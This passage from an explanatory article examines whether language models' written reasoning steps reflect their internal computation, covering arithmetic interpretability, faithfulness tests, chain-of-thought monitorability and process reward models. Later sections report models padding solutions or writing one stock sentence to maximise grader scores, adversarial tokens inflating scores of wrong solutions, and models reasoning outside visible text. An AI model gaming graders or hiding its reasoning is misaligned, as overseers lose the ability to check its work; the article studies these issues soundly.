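The evidence is weakest for the middle stage, where the addition happens. The researchers suppose that the network combines the angles with trigonometric identities, but they could not isolate this computation. The same step is still disputed for the small networks. They also say the Clock may be only one of several methods working together, particularly in Llama-3.1-8B, where the helix for a + b had less effect on the answer. For some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, the helix was less useful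 than a general-purpose summary of the activity, which suggests that the models also represent numbers in other ways.

### One algorithm or many rules

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) had already proposed that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a single method. On this view, many neurons each follow a simple rule that works for some inputs, and together they give the right answer the most support. The study attributed two such rules to one neuron in layer 30, one for results that match the pattern 005 and the other for results between 4 and 6.

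*All for One* (2025) notes that this analysis covers only prompts with two numbers. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) argues that heuristics can't be the full explanation, because models have separate circuits for different digits of the answer. Its interventions on these circuits could selectively change one digit, and the pattern held across many models. In July 2026, *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) still listed paths like Haiku's and geometric representations like the helix as alternatives to the heuristics explanation.

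The accounts may be more compatible than this suggests. A neuron that responds to one position on the circle of period 10 will look like a rule for answers ending in a particular digit, such as 5, and one that responds to part of a much larger circle will look like a rule for answers in a certain range. Haiku's two paths fit both descriptions, and the researchers who traced them regard them as heuristics that resemble more and less precise versions of the helix method. However, some of Haiku's features respond to answers that begin with particular digits, and circles don't describe those well.

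### Six months after August

Llama-3.1-8B's method for answering calendar questions is closer to what a person might write down. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that when the model is asked for the month six months after August, it first adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 to February. Its internal activity for the months forms a circle, so one might have expected it to move halfway round instead, much as the small networks add on a circle.

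They located the addition at layer 18, at the end of the question. Swapping in a different starting month or number of months just before this layer's neurons act could produce the answer that the swap implied. Just after the neurons act, the two inputs had largely merged into a result. The circle of months did not reliably appear at that position until layers 22 to 25, too late for the model to have used it for the addition.

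Feucht and colleagues then copied the relevant activity from "6+8=" into a question about months, and Llama tended to answer February. When they copied the activity from "six months after August" into an addition problem, it tended to answer 14. Sums of 3 and 15 both lead to March, but they produced different numbers in this test, so the model had not yet reduced them to a month.

The patches from months to addition gave the predicted number in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114 instead of 14. That error makes sense if the model uses circles, because 14 and 114 are at the same position on every circle whose period divides 100.

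Feucht and colleagues traced much of the addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in layer 18. When they switched these neurons off, accuracy on ordinary addition fell from 95% to 24%. When they switched off all the layer's other neurons instead, it fell only to 86%. With one exception, the neurons that mattered most for months, weekdays and hours came from this group.

The neurons form clusters, and each cluster works on a circle with a different period. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a summary by the interpretability company where some of the researchers work, shows how this goes for 6 + 8:

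| Period | Position of 6 | Position of 8 | Position of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 10 | 6 | 8 | 4 |

These three circles show only that the sum ends in 4, and larger circles separate 14 from 4 and 24. The small circles still help separate neighbouring numbers, as the extra frequencies do in the small networks. When Feucht and colleagues switched off the two neurons that track odd and even, some of the model's confidence moved from the right answer to the numbers on either side.

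Their account is one of the most detailed for a language model of this size, but it has gaps. To change the model's answer by moving it round the circles, they had to make the circles ten times larger than normal, so other activity probably contributes to the answer. They warn that other models may work differently. They also did not study how the model converts 14 to February, a step it seems to be weak at. On month questions that it got wrong, such as twenty months after October, patching still recovered the right sum (30 in this example) 63% of the time.

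### When a simplified report is true

Suppose that Llama-3.1-8B wrote "August is month 8, and 8 + 6 = 14, which is February". This explanation is faithful at a coarse level because it includes the quantity that the model computes on its way to the answer. It leaves out the finer detail of the circles, the clusters of neurons and everything else that makes the addition work. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* notes that even the phrase "the addition circuit" uses a singular noun for several interacting mechanisms.

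A similar line, "5 + 4 = 9", would misdescribe how a small network adds modulo 7, because that network treats 9 and 2 as the same number. Llama does distinguish 14 from 2. But a grader who saw only the text could not tell whether a further line, "14 − 12 = 2", was faithful, because the model might have learned to link 14 to February without subtracting.

If an explanation can leave things out, it may seem that any sensible explanation is true at some level. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) makes a related argument about the complaint that language models can't explain themselves. People explain an answer by talking about the subject matter rather than listing the activity of their neurons. Models do the same, so it is unfair to demand a trace of the mechanism only from models.

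That is a good reason not to ask for a list of activations, but an explanation can also be wrong about which arithmetic steps were used. Suppose someone adds 36 and 59 by working out 36 + 60 and subtracting 1, then claims to have carried the 1. Their account is false, and we can explain why without describing their brain activity. Like "8 + 6 = 14", "I carried the 1" names an intermediate result and implies that a different result would have changed the answer accordingly. Feucht and colleagues tested this implication for the 14, and it mostly held.

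Researchers have run similar tests on the carry, with much poorer results. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes the sum 17 + 25, where the ones produce a carry. The test is to find the network activity that represents the carry and replace it with the corresponding activity from 30 + 47, which has no carry. If the network carries as people do, its answer should change from 42 to 32. None of the five methods tested did better than chance on the model Gemma-2. On Llama-3.1, the best match between prediction and result was 65%, which *MIB* treats as only a faint sign of success. It concludes that these models may have no carry variable, or may represent it in a more complicated form than the methods could detect.

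Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, had the same difficulty with Olmo-3-7B. Simple classifiers could read the carries from the model's internal activity. But when Dalton tried to change a carry, the best method produced the predicted answer in only 12.5% of 64 test cases, and directly copying the activity never produced it. Dalton cautions that the interventions may have targeted the wrong places.

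Another possibility is that these tests look for the wrong kind of carry. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, had Qwen3-4B add three ten-digit numbers and found that its activity varied smoothly with a quantity they call the carry potential:

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

Here r₁ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, r₂ the sum in the column after that, and so on. Rounding Φ down gives the true carry. In 36 + 59, the ones add up to 15, so Φ for the tens column is 1.5 and the carry is 1. Wen and colleagues propose that the model makes a slightly noisy estimate of Φ and then rounds it. This would explain why its errors are usually off by one and are most common when Φ is close to a whole number.

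If Haiku worked like this, "carried the 1" would be a fair simplification, though it would leave out the rounding, which is the part most likely to go wrong. However, the evidence comes from a different model and a harder task, and much of it shows only that the activity varies with Φ. So far, there is no causal evidence that Haiku carried, although there is a good deal for the 14 in Llama.

### Objections to the evidence

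These models are small or old. GPT-J dates from 2021, and Haiku and Llama-3.1-8B from 2024. More capable models might describe their own workings more accurately. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), the most capable models tested, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, showed the most awareness of their internal states, and the later stages of training also made a large difference. But these experiments were not about arithmetic. One examined how Opus 4.1's internal activity changed when it was told to think about a particular concept.

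After training, the models in *Self-Interpretability* (2025) could report how much weight they gave to various factors in a decision, with about the same accuracy as people. The paper also distinguishes being able to report such things from doing so spontaneously. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) is more sceptical. It argues that a model may explain its own internals better than another model could simply because it already works with those representations, so this advantage is not evidence of introspection in the psychological sense. For grading, the accuracy of the reports matters more than whether they count as introspection.

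Accuracy on a single question wouldn't be enough, though, since a model could describe its method correctly by luck. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) also requires that changing the internal state would change the report, and that the model isn't just inferring the state from its earlier output. To test this for arithmetic, researchers would alter how a model adds and then ask it to explain its method. If Anthropic's hypothesis is right, Haiku would still describe carrying. Nobody seems to have published this test or repeated the 36 + 59 comparison on a current model, so it is unclear how much better the newest models would do.

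Another objection is that the researchers may have missed the carrying. Anthropic acknowledges that its method captures only a fraction of the computation, even for short prompts, and the substitute features for Haiku reproduced the network's activity with an error of about 22%. It is fairly certain that Haiku uses the two paths, because interfering with them changed its answers in largely the expected ways. But these interventions don't rule out that Haiku also does something closer to carrying in the part of the computation that the features don't cover. The evidence is therefore stronger that Haiku left out its main method than that it described a method it didn't use at all.

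The most important objection for process supervision is that Haiku had already answered 95 when the researchers asked for an explanation, so the explanation could not have affected the answer. Under process supervision, a model usually writes its steps first and can use them. Those steps may still be unfaithful. When Haiku had to find the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation that Anthropic found no trace of. But if a model writes "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1" before it answers, it can read the 1 from the text in later passes and add it to the tens. It would then really be carrying the 1, though it might still use a lookup table to get the 15.

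## When the written steps do the computing

A model does part of its work in the text when it writes down an intermediate result, such as a carry in addition, and uses it in a later forward pass. How much of the work happens this way depends largely on how much the network could do without writing anything.

### Why writing adds depth

*RLT(Recurrent Looped Transformer)* (2026), an explainer on a Korean programming forum, notes that an ordinary L-layer transformer applies exactly L layers to predict a token, whether the text so far has 10 tokens or 10,000.

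Suppose that each of 20 numbered boxes contains the number of the next box to open, and the question is where someone who starts at box 7 will be after 12 moves. To answer in one pass, the network has to fit the whole trail into its layers. If it writes down each number as it goes, the next pass starts at the bottom layer with that number already in the text, and it has only one more box to open. After T written tokens, a result may have gone through the layers T + 1 times, so the longest possible chain of dependent operations grows from L layers to

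(T + 1) × L

With 40 layers and 100 written tokens, that is 4,040 instead of 40.

Layers don't correspond one-to-one with steps of reasoning, because each layer can do many things in parallel. A network could first work out where every box leads in one move, then in two, four and eight, and combine the last two results to cover all 12 moves. Shortcuts like this make it hard to tell from the number of layers which tasks need written steps. A long enough trail will still exceed what the network can do without them.

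### Dots instead of words

Extra tokens might also help just by giving the network more places to compute, whatever the tokens are. Lanham, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) by replacing a model's reasoning with meaningless filler. They concluded that extra computation alone did not explain why chain of thought helps.

A year later, in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), Pfau, Merrill and Bowman got a different result with small transformers they had trained for the purpose. These networks could solve two algorithmic tasks after a row of dots, but not when answering immediately. One task was to decide whether any three items in a list add up to zero.

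The dots help because the network runs its layers at every position in the text. It can process different combinations of items at different dots, and the higher layers at the answer position can then collect the results. But every dot is the same token, so the dots can't carry a result back to the bottom layer for another round of computation. The extra computation therefore runs in parallel, which suits a search through independent combinations. It would help much less with a trail of boxes, where each move depends on the last.

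The networks learned to use the dots only with very specific training, so the result shows that this is possible but not that ordinary language models do it. Pfau and colleagues were concerned that normal-looking sentences could do the same job as the dots. A model might benefit from writing a paragraph even if nothing in it was relevant to the answer.

### Editing, deleting and truncating

To find out whether the content of a step matters, researchers interfere with it and watch the answer. The usual tests are to edit a step, to delete it, or to cut the text short and make the model answer at once. Take a model that solves the pen problem by writing "3 × 12 = 36, 36 − 7 = 29":

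| Test | Result that suggests the step is load-bearing | Why the answer might stay at 29 anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the first line to "3 × 12 = 35" and let the model continue | It answers 28 | It ignored the line, or it noticed the mistake and silently used 36 |
| Delete the first line | It gets the answer wrong | It didn't need the line, or "36 − 7" still supplies the number |
| Truncate the text before the first line and ask for the answer | It can't yet answer 29 | It can do the whole problem in one pass |

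Truncation shows whether a model needs its steps, but a model may use steps it doesn't need, just as someone who can work out 3 × 12 mentally may still read the 36 off the page. Editing the steps tests use more directly, provided that researchers check what the answer changes to. A mistake the model would never have made may confuse it into answering 41, which would not show that it had subtracted 7 from the edited number.

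Lanham and colleagues found that models relied heavily on their written reasoning for some tasks and mostly ignored it for others. Larger and more capable models relied on it less for most of the tasks.

A step that passes the editing test still may not describe the method the model used within each forward pass. If changing 36 to 35 changes the answer from 29 to 28, we learn something coarse about the model's method: one stretch of hidden computation wrote a number that the next one read. But the network might have retrieved 36 from memory, or combined a rough size with a last digit, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does for 36 + 59. The edit would have the same effect in either case, because it changes only the number passed between stretches.

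### A network that learns to skip its own step

Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, studied when a network starts and stops using what it writes. They trained small transformers, most with three layers, on two million chains of arithmetic modulo 97, such as

2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96

The first part is the prompt, the second is a written step, and the last is the answer. The networks learned by predicting each next token, with no reward.

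Wang and colleagues then corrupted some of the training chains in two ways, always leaving the answer that was right for the original problem:

- **Prompt noise** replaced one of the numbers in the multiplication. In 2 × 40 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96, only the written step leads to the answer.
- **Reasoning noise** replaced the result of the multiplication. In 2 × 9 − 19 → 53 − 19 → 96, only the prompt does.

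Prompt noise therefore favors relying on the step, while reasoning noise favors skipping it and working from the prompt. Wang and colleagues call a network's reasoning faithful if it writes the right step and takes its answer from that step alone. By the definitions used so far, such a step is valid and load-bearing, but whether it is faithful remains open, because editing "18 − 19" can't show whether the network subtracts by rotating points on circles.

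They put a random number into the step and counted how often the network's top answer stayed the same. They also counted how often the network reached the right answer after writing a wrong step itself. Both rates were close to zero when reasoning noise was low, and rose steeply once it passed a threshold that depended on the amount of prompt noise.

The networks used the step even when the training data had no noise, although recalculating everything from the prompt would have predicted those chains equally well. Wang and colleagues suggest that training favours the simpler rule, and finishing from the step takes one operation instead of the two needed from the prompt. To test this, they made the prompts longer, as in (a + b) × c − d, while keeping the last step equally simple. The networks then tolerated more reasoning noise before they began to skip. Swapping the order of the prompt and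 the step indicated that the difference in difficulty mattered, not their positions.

The same network could also change its method during training. With 1% prompt noise and 10% reasoning noise, it went through these phases:

1. It learned the format, putting operators and arrows in the right places.
2. It took its answers mostly from the written step.
3. It used both the prompt and the step. If they led to different answers, it spread its probability almost evenly over all 97 numbers.
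4. It took its answers mostly from the prompt and ignored the step.

With both kinds of noise at 10%, the network stayed in the third phase. With 10% prompt noise and 1% reasoning noise, it never went on to ignore the step. The boundaries between phases also varied with the random starting point, so no simple formula predicts when a network will switch.

Wang and colleagues see the third phase as an early form of self-checking. It also exposes a weakness in the editing test. Changing the step in this phase disturbs the answer, so anyone who looked only for a change would conclude that the network uses the step to compute the answer. But the network doesn't continue the calculation from the new number. It seems to compare the step with the prompt and become uncertain when the two don't match.

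A person reading the output would have trouble noticing any of this, because whenever the network writes a correct step and a correct answer, the chain looks the same in the second phase as in the fourth.

One of the study's further results is less convincing. For chains of the form (a − b) × c → d × c modulo 38, it reported more skipping when c was 0, 2 or 19, values that can make the answer easier to guess. But some of this apparent skipping comes from the arithmetic. When c is 0, the answer is 0 whatever d is, so editing d can't change it, even for a network that depends entirely on the step. When c is 19, a random edit leaves the right answer unchanged half the time.

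The main finding, which doesn't have this problem, is that a network that can use or skip its intermediate step may do either, depending on which was more reliable in training and which is simpler. It is uncertain how far this applies to large models, because the task has only one intermediate step and the study did not include reinforcement learning.

### Steps under outcome supervision

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) studied reinforcement learning in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*. In their main experiments, they trained Qwen2.5-3B, a language model with 3 billion parameters, on 40 kinds of puzzle from the ReasoningGym collection. The model wrote its reasoning and then an answer, and was rewarded only for the answer.

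They scored the reasoning in two ways. The first, causal importance, is a truncation test repeated along the whole text:

CIR = (1/T) Σ_k JS(p_k, p_T)

T is the number of reasoning tokens, and p_k is the probability that the model gives its final answer when it has to stop reasoning after k tokens. JS measures how different two probabilities are, and is 0 when they are equal. A score near 0 means the model was about as likely to give that answer at the start as after all its reasoning.

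The second score, sufficiency, tests whether a reader can work from the written reasoning alone. Yu and colleagues removed explicit statements of the answer from the reasoning and gave the rest to another model, GPT-4o mini, once with the question and once without. If GPT-4o mini gave the same answer both times, they counted the reasoning as sufficient. The test is lenient because reasoning can pass without including every necessary step.

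Training on answers did not reliably improve either score. Causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and ended below 0.1 on 18. Sufficiency fell on 17. Both scores rose consistently only on tasks where accuracy had improved by more than 50 percentage points. In a geometry task, the model learned to write out slopes, line equations and the point where the lines cross, and the scores rose. In a task that involved rearranging a grid of numbers, the model's accuracy could improve while its reasoning shrank to a general plan with no intermediate grids.

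A low causal importance score is ambiguous because it is an average over all the tokens. If the answer depended on one early line and the rest was padding, the score would still be low. Yu and colleagues got better evidence from a second experiment, in which they trained separate models to answer the same puzzles without any reasoning. On tasks where both scores had ended below 0.15, these models did about as well as the ones that reasoned, averaging 5 percentage points better. On the other tasks, the models that reasoned did 18 points better. So on the low-scoring tasks, the written steps had contributed little or nothing to what the model learned.

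It would be natural to conclude that those puzzles were simply too easy to need steps, but a third experiment suggests otherwise. For eight tasks on which both scores were close to zero, the researchers first had the model imitate a few worked explanations from a stronger model, o3-mini, leaving out the final answers. They then trained it on answers as before:

| Explanations imitated first | Causal importance after training | Sufficiency after training |
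|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at around 30% without the explanations and reached roughly 50% to 63% with the larger sets. Useful steps existed for these tasks, but rewarding answers alone had not led the model to find them. (Adding either score to the reward also raised both, without lowering accuracy.)

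The models were small and had no earlier training in extended reasoning, and the tasks were mostly puzzles, so the proportions may be quite different for a current frontier model. But the experiments show that a model that writes out its reasoning can become more accurate for reasons other than what it writes.

### How much models can do without writing

The more a model can do in a single pass, the fewer of its written steps it needs. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) examined how well models reason without a chain of thought. This ability improved as the underlying models got better at predicting text (as their perplexity fell), and some changes in architecture improved it too.

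This trend would be hard to avoid, because the basic aim of a language model's initial training is to predict text better. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence of a strong correlation between the two and asks the leading companies to publish the relationship for their own models.

OpenAI also studied models' ability to control what appears in their chain of thought. Reinforcement learning and training on model-written data can increase this ability. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect proxies for how easily people can monitor a model's reasoning, but still concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent. Similarly, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, draws on the institute's own tests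 of unreleased models and finds that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

Like truncation, testing a model without a chain of thought shows what it could do without its steps, but not whether it ignores the steps it does write. If the model still answers correctly, then correct steps and a correct answer are no longer evidence that the steps were necessary.

### Looped networks and GPT-6 Astra

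Some newer designs avoid the fixed limit on depth. A looped transformer runs the same layers several times before it produces a token, so k layers used n times give a depth of k × n without adding weights. A 2025 Google paper, cited by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 in *OpenAI新Transformer火了，Astra架构首次曝光* (2026), found that such a network performs nearly as well as an ordinary one with k × n layers on many reasoning tasks.

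Unwritten computation can run for thousands of steps. *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* (Liu, 2026) reports a looped model with only 7 million parameters that solves 97.9% of the puzzles in Sudoku-Extreme, with results that kept improving beyond 20,000 effective steps. Earlier looped models tended to overwrite correct deductions, so this one learns which past results to keep. A person solving a hard sudoku would pencil in candidates and cross them out, but this model keeps its equivalent of those notes in its internal activity, where a step grader would have nothing to read.

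Other designs carry hidden results from one token to the next. *RLT(Recurrent Looped Transformer)* describes a design by Zhang, Feng and Qin in which the chain of internal computation gets longer with every token, whatever the token is. In *Learn Your Own Thoughts*, Gatmiry, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) trained networks to pass themselves lists of numbers instead of a chain of thought in words. The networks learned useful intermediate values from correct answers alone, on tasks including multi-digit addition. Their answers may well depend on those values, but no one can grade the values as steps because they aren't written in a readable language.

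It is unclear how much of this applies to the most capable public models. Shortly before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the news site The Information reported, citing inside sources, that Astra uses a looped design that can hide some or all of its reasoning. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that safety researchers also said the model seemed to do less of its reasoning in visible text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the company's current frontier models, including Astra, are within a factor of two of GPT-4's depth. If he is right, Astra could still use looping, but with far fewer rounds than the thousands in the sudoku model.

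The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka doubts that looping explains Astra's shorter reasoning. His article *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (2026) treats the idea that Astra hides its reasoning as a rumour. A Chinese translation, 机器之心's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*, summarises his alternative explanation, which is that a better model makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less, so it needs less written reasoning. Astra's own documentation reports that its reasoning has become harder to monitor, but Raschka sees no evidence that looping is the cause.

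If Astra writes less because it goes down fewer dead ends, the remaining steps could still do as much of the computing as before. But if it writes less because it now does several steps in one pass, graders can no longer see some of the computing. We can't tell which explanation is right from the length of the text. Knowing the architecture wouldn't be enough either, because an ordinary network can also learn to do more with the layers it has.

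### What the steps have to carry

The evidence supports a rough rule:

*The harder a task is relative to what one forward pass can do, the more of the computation the written steps must carry.*

A model with an ordinary architecture can solve tasks beyond that limit only by writing intermediate results into its text. It can solve tasks within the limit with or without using its written steps, and its training determines which it does.

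The limit also changes as models improve. Some steps that one model needs are optional for a better one, so the results of a causal test apply only to the model tested.

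## How step graders are built and what they score

A process reward model (PRM) scores written steps without testing whether they caused the model's answer. What the scores mean depends on how the designers split solutions into steps, labelled them, trained the grader and combined the scores.

### Steps, labels and training

Solutions are usually split into steps by their layout. Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI trained the model that wrote their solutions to put each step on a new line, and then treated every line as a step. The number of scores a solution gets therefore depends on how many lines the model writes.

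OpenAI's labellers marked each step of a solution positive, neutral or negative. To avoid a negative label, a step had to be correct, reasonable and appropriate in context, and any calculations in it had to be easy to verify. A positive step also had to make progress towards the solution. The labellers knew the right answer but didn't see a worked solution, because the researchers didn't want to bias them towards one path. For most of the project, the labellers stopped at the first negative step. The training set had about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions.

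The researchers chose mostly solutions that had wrong answers but high scores from their current PRM, since each had to contain a mistake that the PRM had missed. If they had chosen solutions at random, much of the labelling effort would have gone to obvious mistakes. In a smaller simulation, their method made labelling about 2.6 times as efficient.

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind had used a different rule the year before. Their labellers did see a reference solution, and they looked for the first major mistake, a step that contained wrong information or that the model would have to undo to reach the right answer. Steps before the mistake counted as correct, and the mistake and everything after it counted as incorrect, even a later line that was true in itself. After removing unreliable labellers, they had 9,856 labels on 1,560 solutions.

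A PRM usually starts out as an ordinary language model. At the end of each step it predicts the label, and training adjusts its weights to reduce the loss

L = −Σ_i [ y_i log r_i + (1 − y_i) log(1 − r_i) ]

Here y_i is 1 if the label for step i is good and 0 if it is bad, and r_i is the probability that the PRM gives to "good". For a good step, a prediction of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss and a prediction of 0.1 adds 2.30. The formula stays the same whatever "good" means, so the labels alone determine what the PRM learns to score.

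### From many scores to one

Suppose a PRM gives the three steps of a solution 0.9, 0.9 and 0.4. The model then pads the solution with five lines that repeat what it has already written, and each of these scores 0.95. If the padding doesn't affect the original three scores, the usual ways of combining them give:

| Rule | Three steps | With five lines of padding |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.32 | 0.25 |
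| Minimum | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Average | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| Sum | 2.20 | 6.95 |

Multiplying the step scores together treats them as probabilities and estimates the chance that every step is right. Lightman and colleagues used this method and noted that it slightly favours short solutions. Using the lowest step score instead made little difference. When they picked the best of 1,860 solutions to each problem, the product gave the right answer 78.2% of the time and the minimum 77.6%.

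They were choosing among finished solutions, though. In reinforcement learning, the model can change how it writes to suit the rule. Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026), in *EST-PRM*, work out what padding does to an average. If k steps have an average score of a, then adding m lines with an average score of b changes the result by

m/(k + m) × (b − a)

Padding therefore raises the reward whenever the extra lines score better than the existing ones, and lines that add nothing new can easily do so. *ScalePRM* (2025) reports that models learn to pad their solutions. In one experiment, the average step score made up 40% of the reward, and a verdict on the whole solution made up the rest. The models broke simple operations into more and more sub-steps, and their reward rose along with the number of steps.

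### Three kinds of step quality

The OpenAI and DeepMind labels are mainly judgments of validity. A PRM trained on them estimates

validity(i) = P(a person would approve step i | question, steps 1 to i)

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the person with a calculation. A second language model, the completer, starts from the end of step i and finishes the solution N times. The label is the share of these attempts that reach the right answer:

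potential(i) = (attempts that reach the right answer) / N

A cruder version gives the step a 1 if any attempt succeeds and a 0 otherwise. The researchers trained their PRM on this version, with N = 8 attempts per step. This scoring needs only problems with known answers, so it avoids the cost of human labels. Reinforcement learning with the PRM raised Mistral-7B's accuracy on competition problems from 28.6% to 33.0%, compared with 31.3% for an outcome-trained grader.

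Potential is outcome supervision applied to each step, with no check on whether the step is true. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise, a step's potential is an estimate of Q, the expected reward if the completer writes the rest of the solution after that step.

The third kind of label measures how close a step is to a reference solution. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *P2S*, wanted step rewards for subjects such as medicine, where answers are hard to check automatically. (This is not the team that studied the Clock and the Pizza.) During training, their method shows the model a question together with its right answer and has it write several explanations. The one that makes the right answer most probable becomes the reference. A step then scores well if it makes the rest of the reference easier to predict:

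closeness(i) = max_t [ log P(R_t | question, steps 1 to i) − log P(R_t | question, masked steps) ]

R_t is the reference from its own step t to the end, and P is the probability that the model would write it. The second term removes credit for text the model would probably have written anyway. The last step's score is instead the log-probability of the right answer after all the reasoning. A weighted average then combines the scores, with more weight on later steps.

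Zhong and colleagues call the result a "path faithfulness reward". It measures how faithful the written steps are to the reference, not whether they describe the computation that produced the answer.

### Scoring an unusual solution

Take 36 + 59 again, and suppose a model writes:

1. "36 + 59 is more than 35 + 55 = 90 and less than 40 + 59 = 99."
2. "6 + 9 = 15, so the sum ends in 5."
3. "The only number between 90 and 99 that ends in 5 is 95."

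Every line is valid, and the approach resembles what Claude 3.5 Haiku does internally, with one estimate of the size and one calculation of the last digit. But few people would write this down. The standard solution would begin "6 + 9 = 15, write 5 and carry 1", and suppose that the reference does too. With invented numbers, the three kinds of label might treat the first lines like this:

| Label | Unusual first line | Standard first line |
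|---|---|---|
| Validity | 9 of 10 people approve: 0.9 | 10 of 10 people approve: 1.0 |
| Potential | 8 of 8 attempts reach 95: 1.0 | 8 of 8 attempts reach 95: 1.0 |
| Closeness | Probability of the rest of the reference rises from 0.10 to 0.12: log 1.2 = 0.18 | It rises from 0.10 to 0.80: log 8 = 2.08 |

Of the three, only closeness depends directly on which method the steps use. It favors the reference's method, so the line about carrying would have scored worse if the reference had used upper and lower bounds. But the reference will often be the standard solution, because models learn to explain arithmetic from people who carry.

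The pressure is weaker than it looks in the table. The formula takes the best match with any later part of the reference, so the unusual solution's score can catch up on its second line, which also contains 6 + 9 = 15. In the version that Zhong and colleagues combine with an outcome reward, closeness counts only when all the model's well-formed attempts at a question fail, so an unusual solution that gets the right answer loses no reward.

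Validity and potential can still favour familiar solutions indirectly. A labeller might think it unreasonable to put bounds on a sum that takes two seconds to work out exactly. Potential depends on what the completer can finish. Suppose an unfamiliar but correct first step leads the completer to the right answer once in 1,000 attempts. With eight attempts, the step has less than a 1% chance of getting a good label. A false step can also get a good label, for example if a model writes "36 + 59 is about 70" and the completer ignores this and adds correctly.

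### What the early experiments measured

Uesato and colleagues cut "reasoning error" to 3.4%, but this metric measures only the validity of the text, as human raters judged it. In one of their examples, a rater read the text so literally that they marked a solution about counting fish as wrong because of a blank step before the final answer, though the researchers would have accepted the solution.

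The figure is also less precise than it looks. Raters checked 200 solutions from each model, and two raters agreed 87% of the time on whether a solution had errors. But most solutions had no errors, so the raters would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this and is 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.34. For the best system, the error rate was 0.0% if both raters had to find an error and 6.8% if one was enough.

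Most of the reduction in reasoning error came from using a grader at all. For the model that imitated human solutions, the reasoning error was 11.4% when choosing the most common answer, 4.4% when an answer-trained grader chose the solution, and 3.5% when a step-trained grader did. The researchers had few step labels, so they started the step-trained grader from the weights of the answer-trained one.

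The step-trained grader also guided reinforcement learning. The model proposed 96 candidates for each next step and the grader picked one, for up to 15 steps. The model then learned to imitate the resulting solutions. It got 12.9% of answers wrong, compared with 12.7% for the system whose grader had learned only from answers, and the two were also close on reasoning error.

Lightman and colleagues judged their graders only by final answers and didn't report reasoning error. The step-trained grader scored 78.2%, compared with 72.4% for an outcome-trained grader and 69.6% for a simple vote among the solutions. Because the two graders had learned from different sets of solutions, the researchers ran a fairer comparison with smaller models, using their large step-trained grader in place of human labellers. Training on step labels again gave better results, regardless of the number of solutions.

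Their PRM still missed errors that a careful reader would catch. In one problem, Bob returns a ball to Alice, and the solution counts five ways for it to be the same colour as the one he took, because there are five colours. The count is wrong because Bob then has two balls of that colour to choose from. The PRM accepted this step, which sounds reasonable.

### Training a model to please the grader

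A grader that accepts an occasional plausible mistake may be good enough for choosing between solutions. It is riskier as a source of rewards, because training will make those mistakes more common. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on problems from AIME 2024, a difficult American mathematics competition, with the scores of a PRM as its only reward. They did this with two publicly available PRMs:

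- **Skywork** estimates the chance of success, and the reward was its score for the last step. It rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while the model never solved more than 3% to 4% of the problems. Its solutions became elaborate without becoming correct.
- **Qwen** looks for the first mistake, and the reward was its lowest score for any step. It reached a perfect 1.0 within 100 updates, while accuracy fell to 0%. The model had learned to write "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step" and nothing else.

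The researchers then tested how much of Skywork's higher score was due to style. They gave the original and the trained model problems from the 2025 competition, and had another model reword the trained model's solutions without changing the mathematics. The original model's solutions averaged 0.246, the trained model's 0.641, and the reworded ones 0.472. Rewording therefore removed

(0.641 − 0.472) / (0.641 − 0.246) = 43%

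of the gain. The other 57% survived, but the trained model had still got nearly all of its training problems wrong, so this part can't reflect much correct mathematics either.

This test was harsh because the model could solve hardly any of the problems at the start, which left few correct solutions for training to reinforce, and because it got no reward for right answers. *Math-Shepherd* had used step rewards to improve models that were already fairly capable, on easier problems. The experiment shows that step graders can fail badly under these conditions, but it doesn't measure how often that happens in normal use.

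The graders' sensitivity to wording showed up only in solutions from a model that had trained on their scores. When Tiwari and colleagues reworded ordinary solutions in tests without training, the scores usually changed by less than 0.1, which suggested that style had little effect.

They also searched for text that would raise the scores of wrong solutions. For a small version of Skywork, adding 100 tokens, mostly connecting words such as "Therefore" and formatting marks, raised the average score of eight unseen wrong solutions from 0.305 to 0.924. For a larger version, the score rose only from 0.320 to 0.377.

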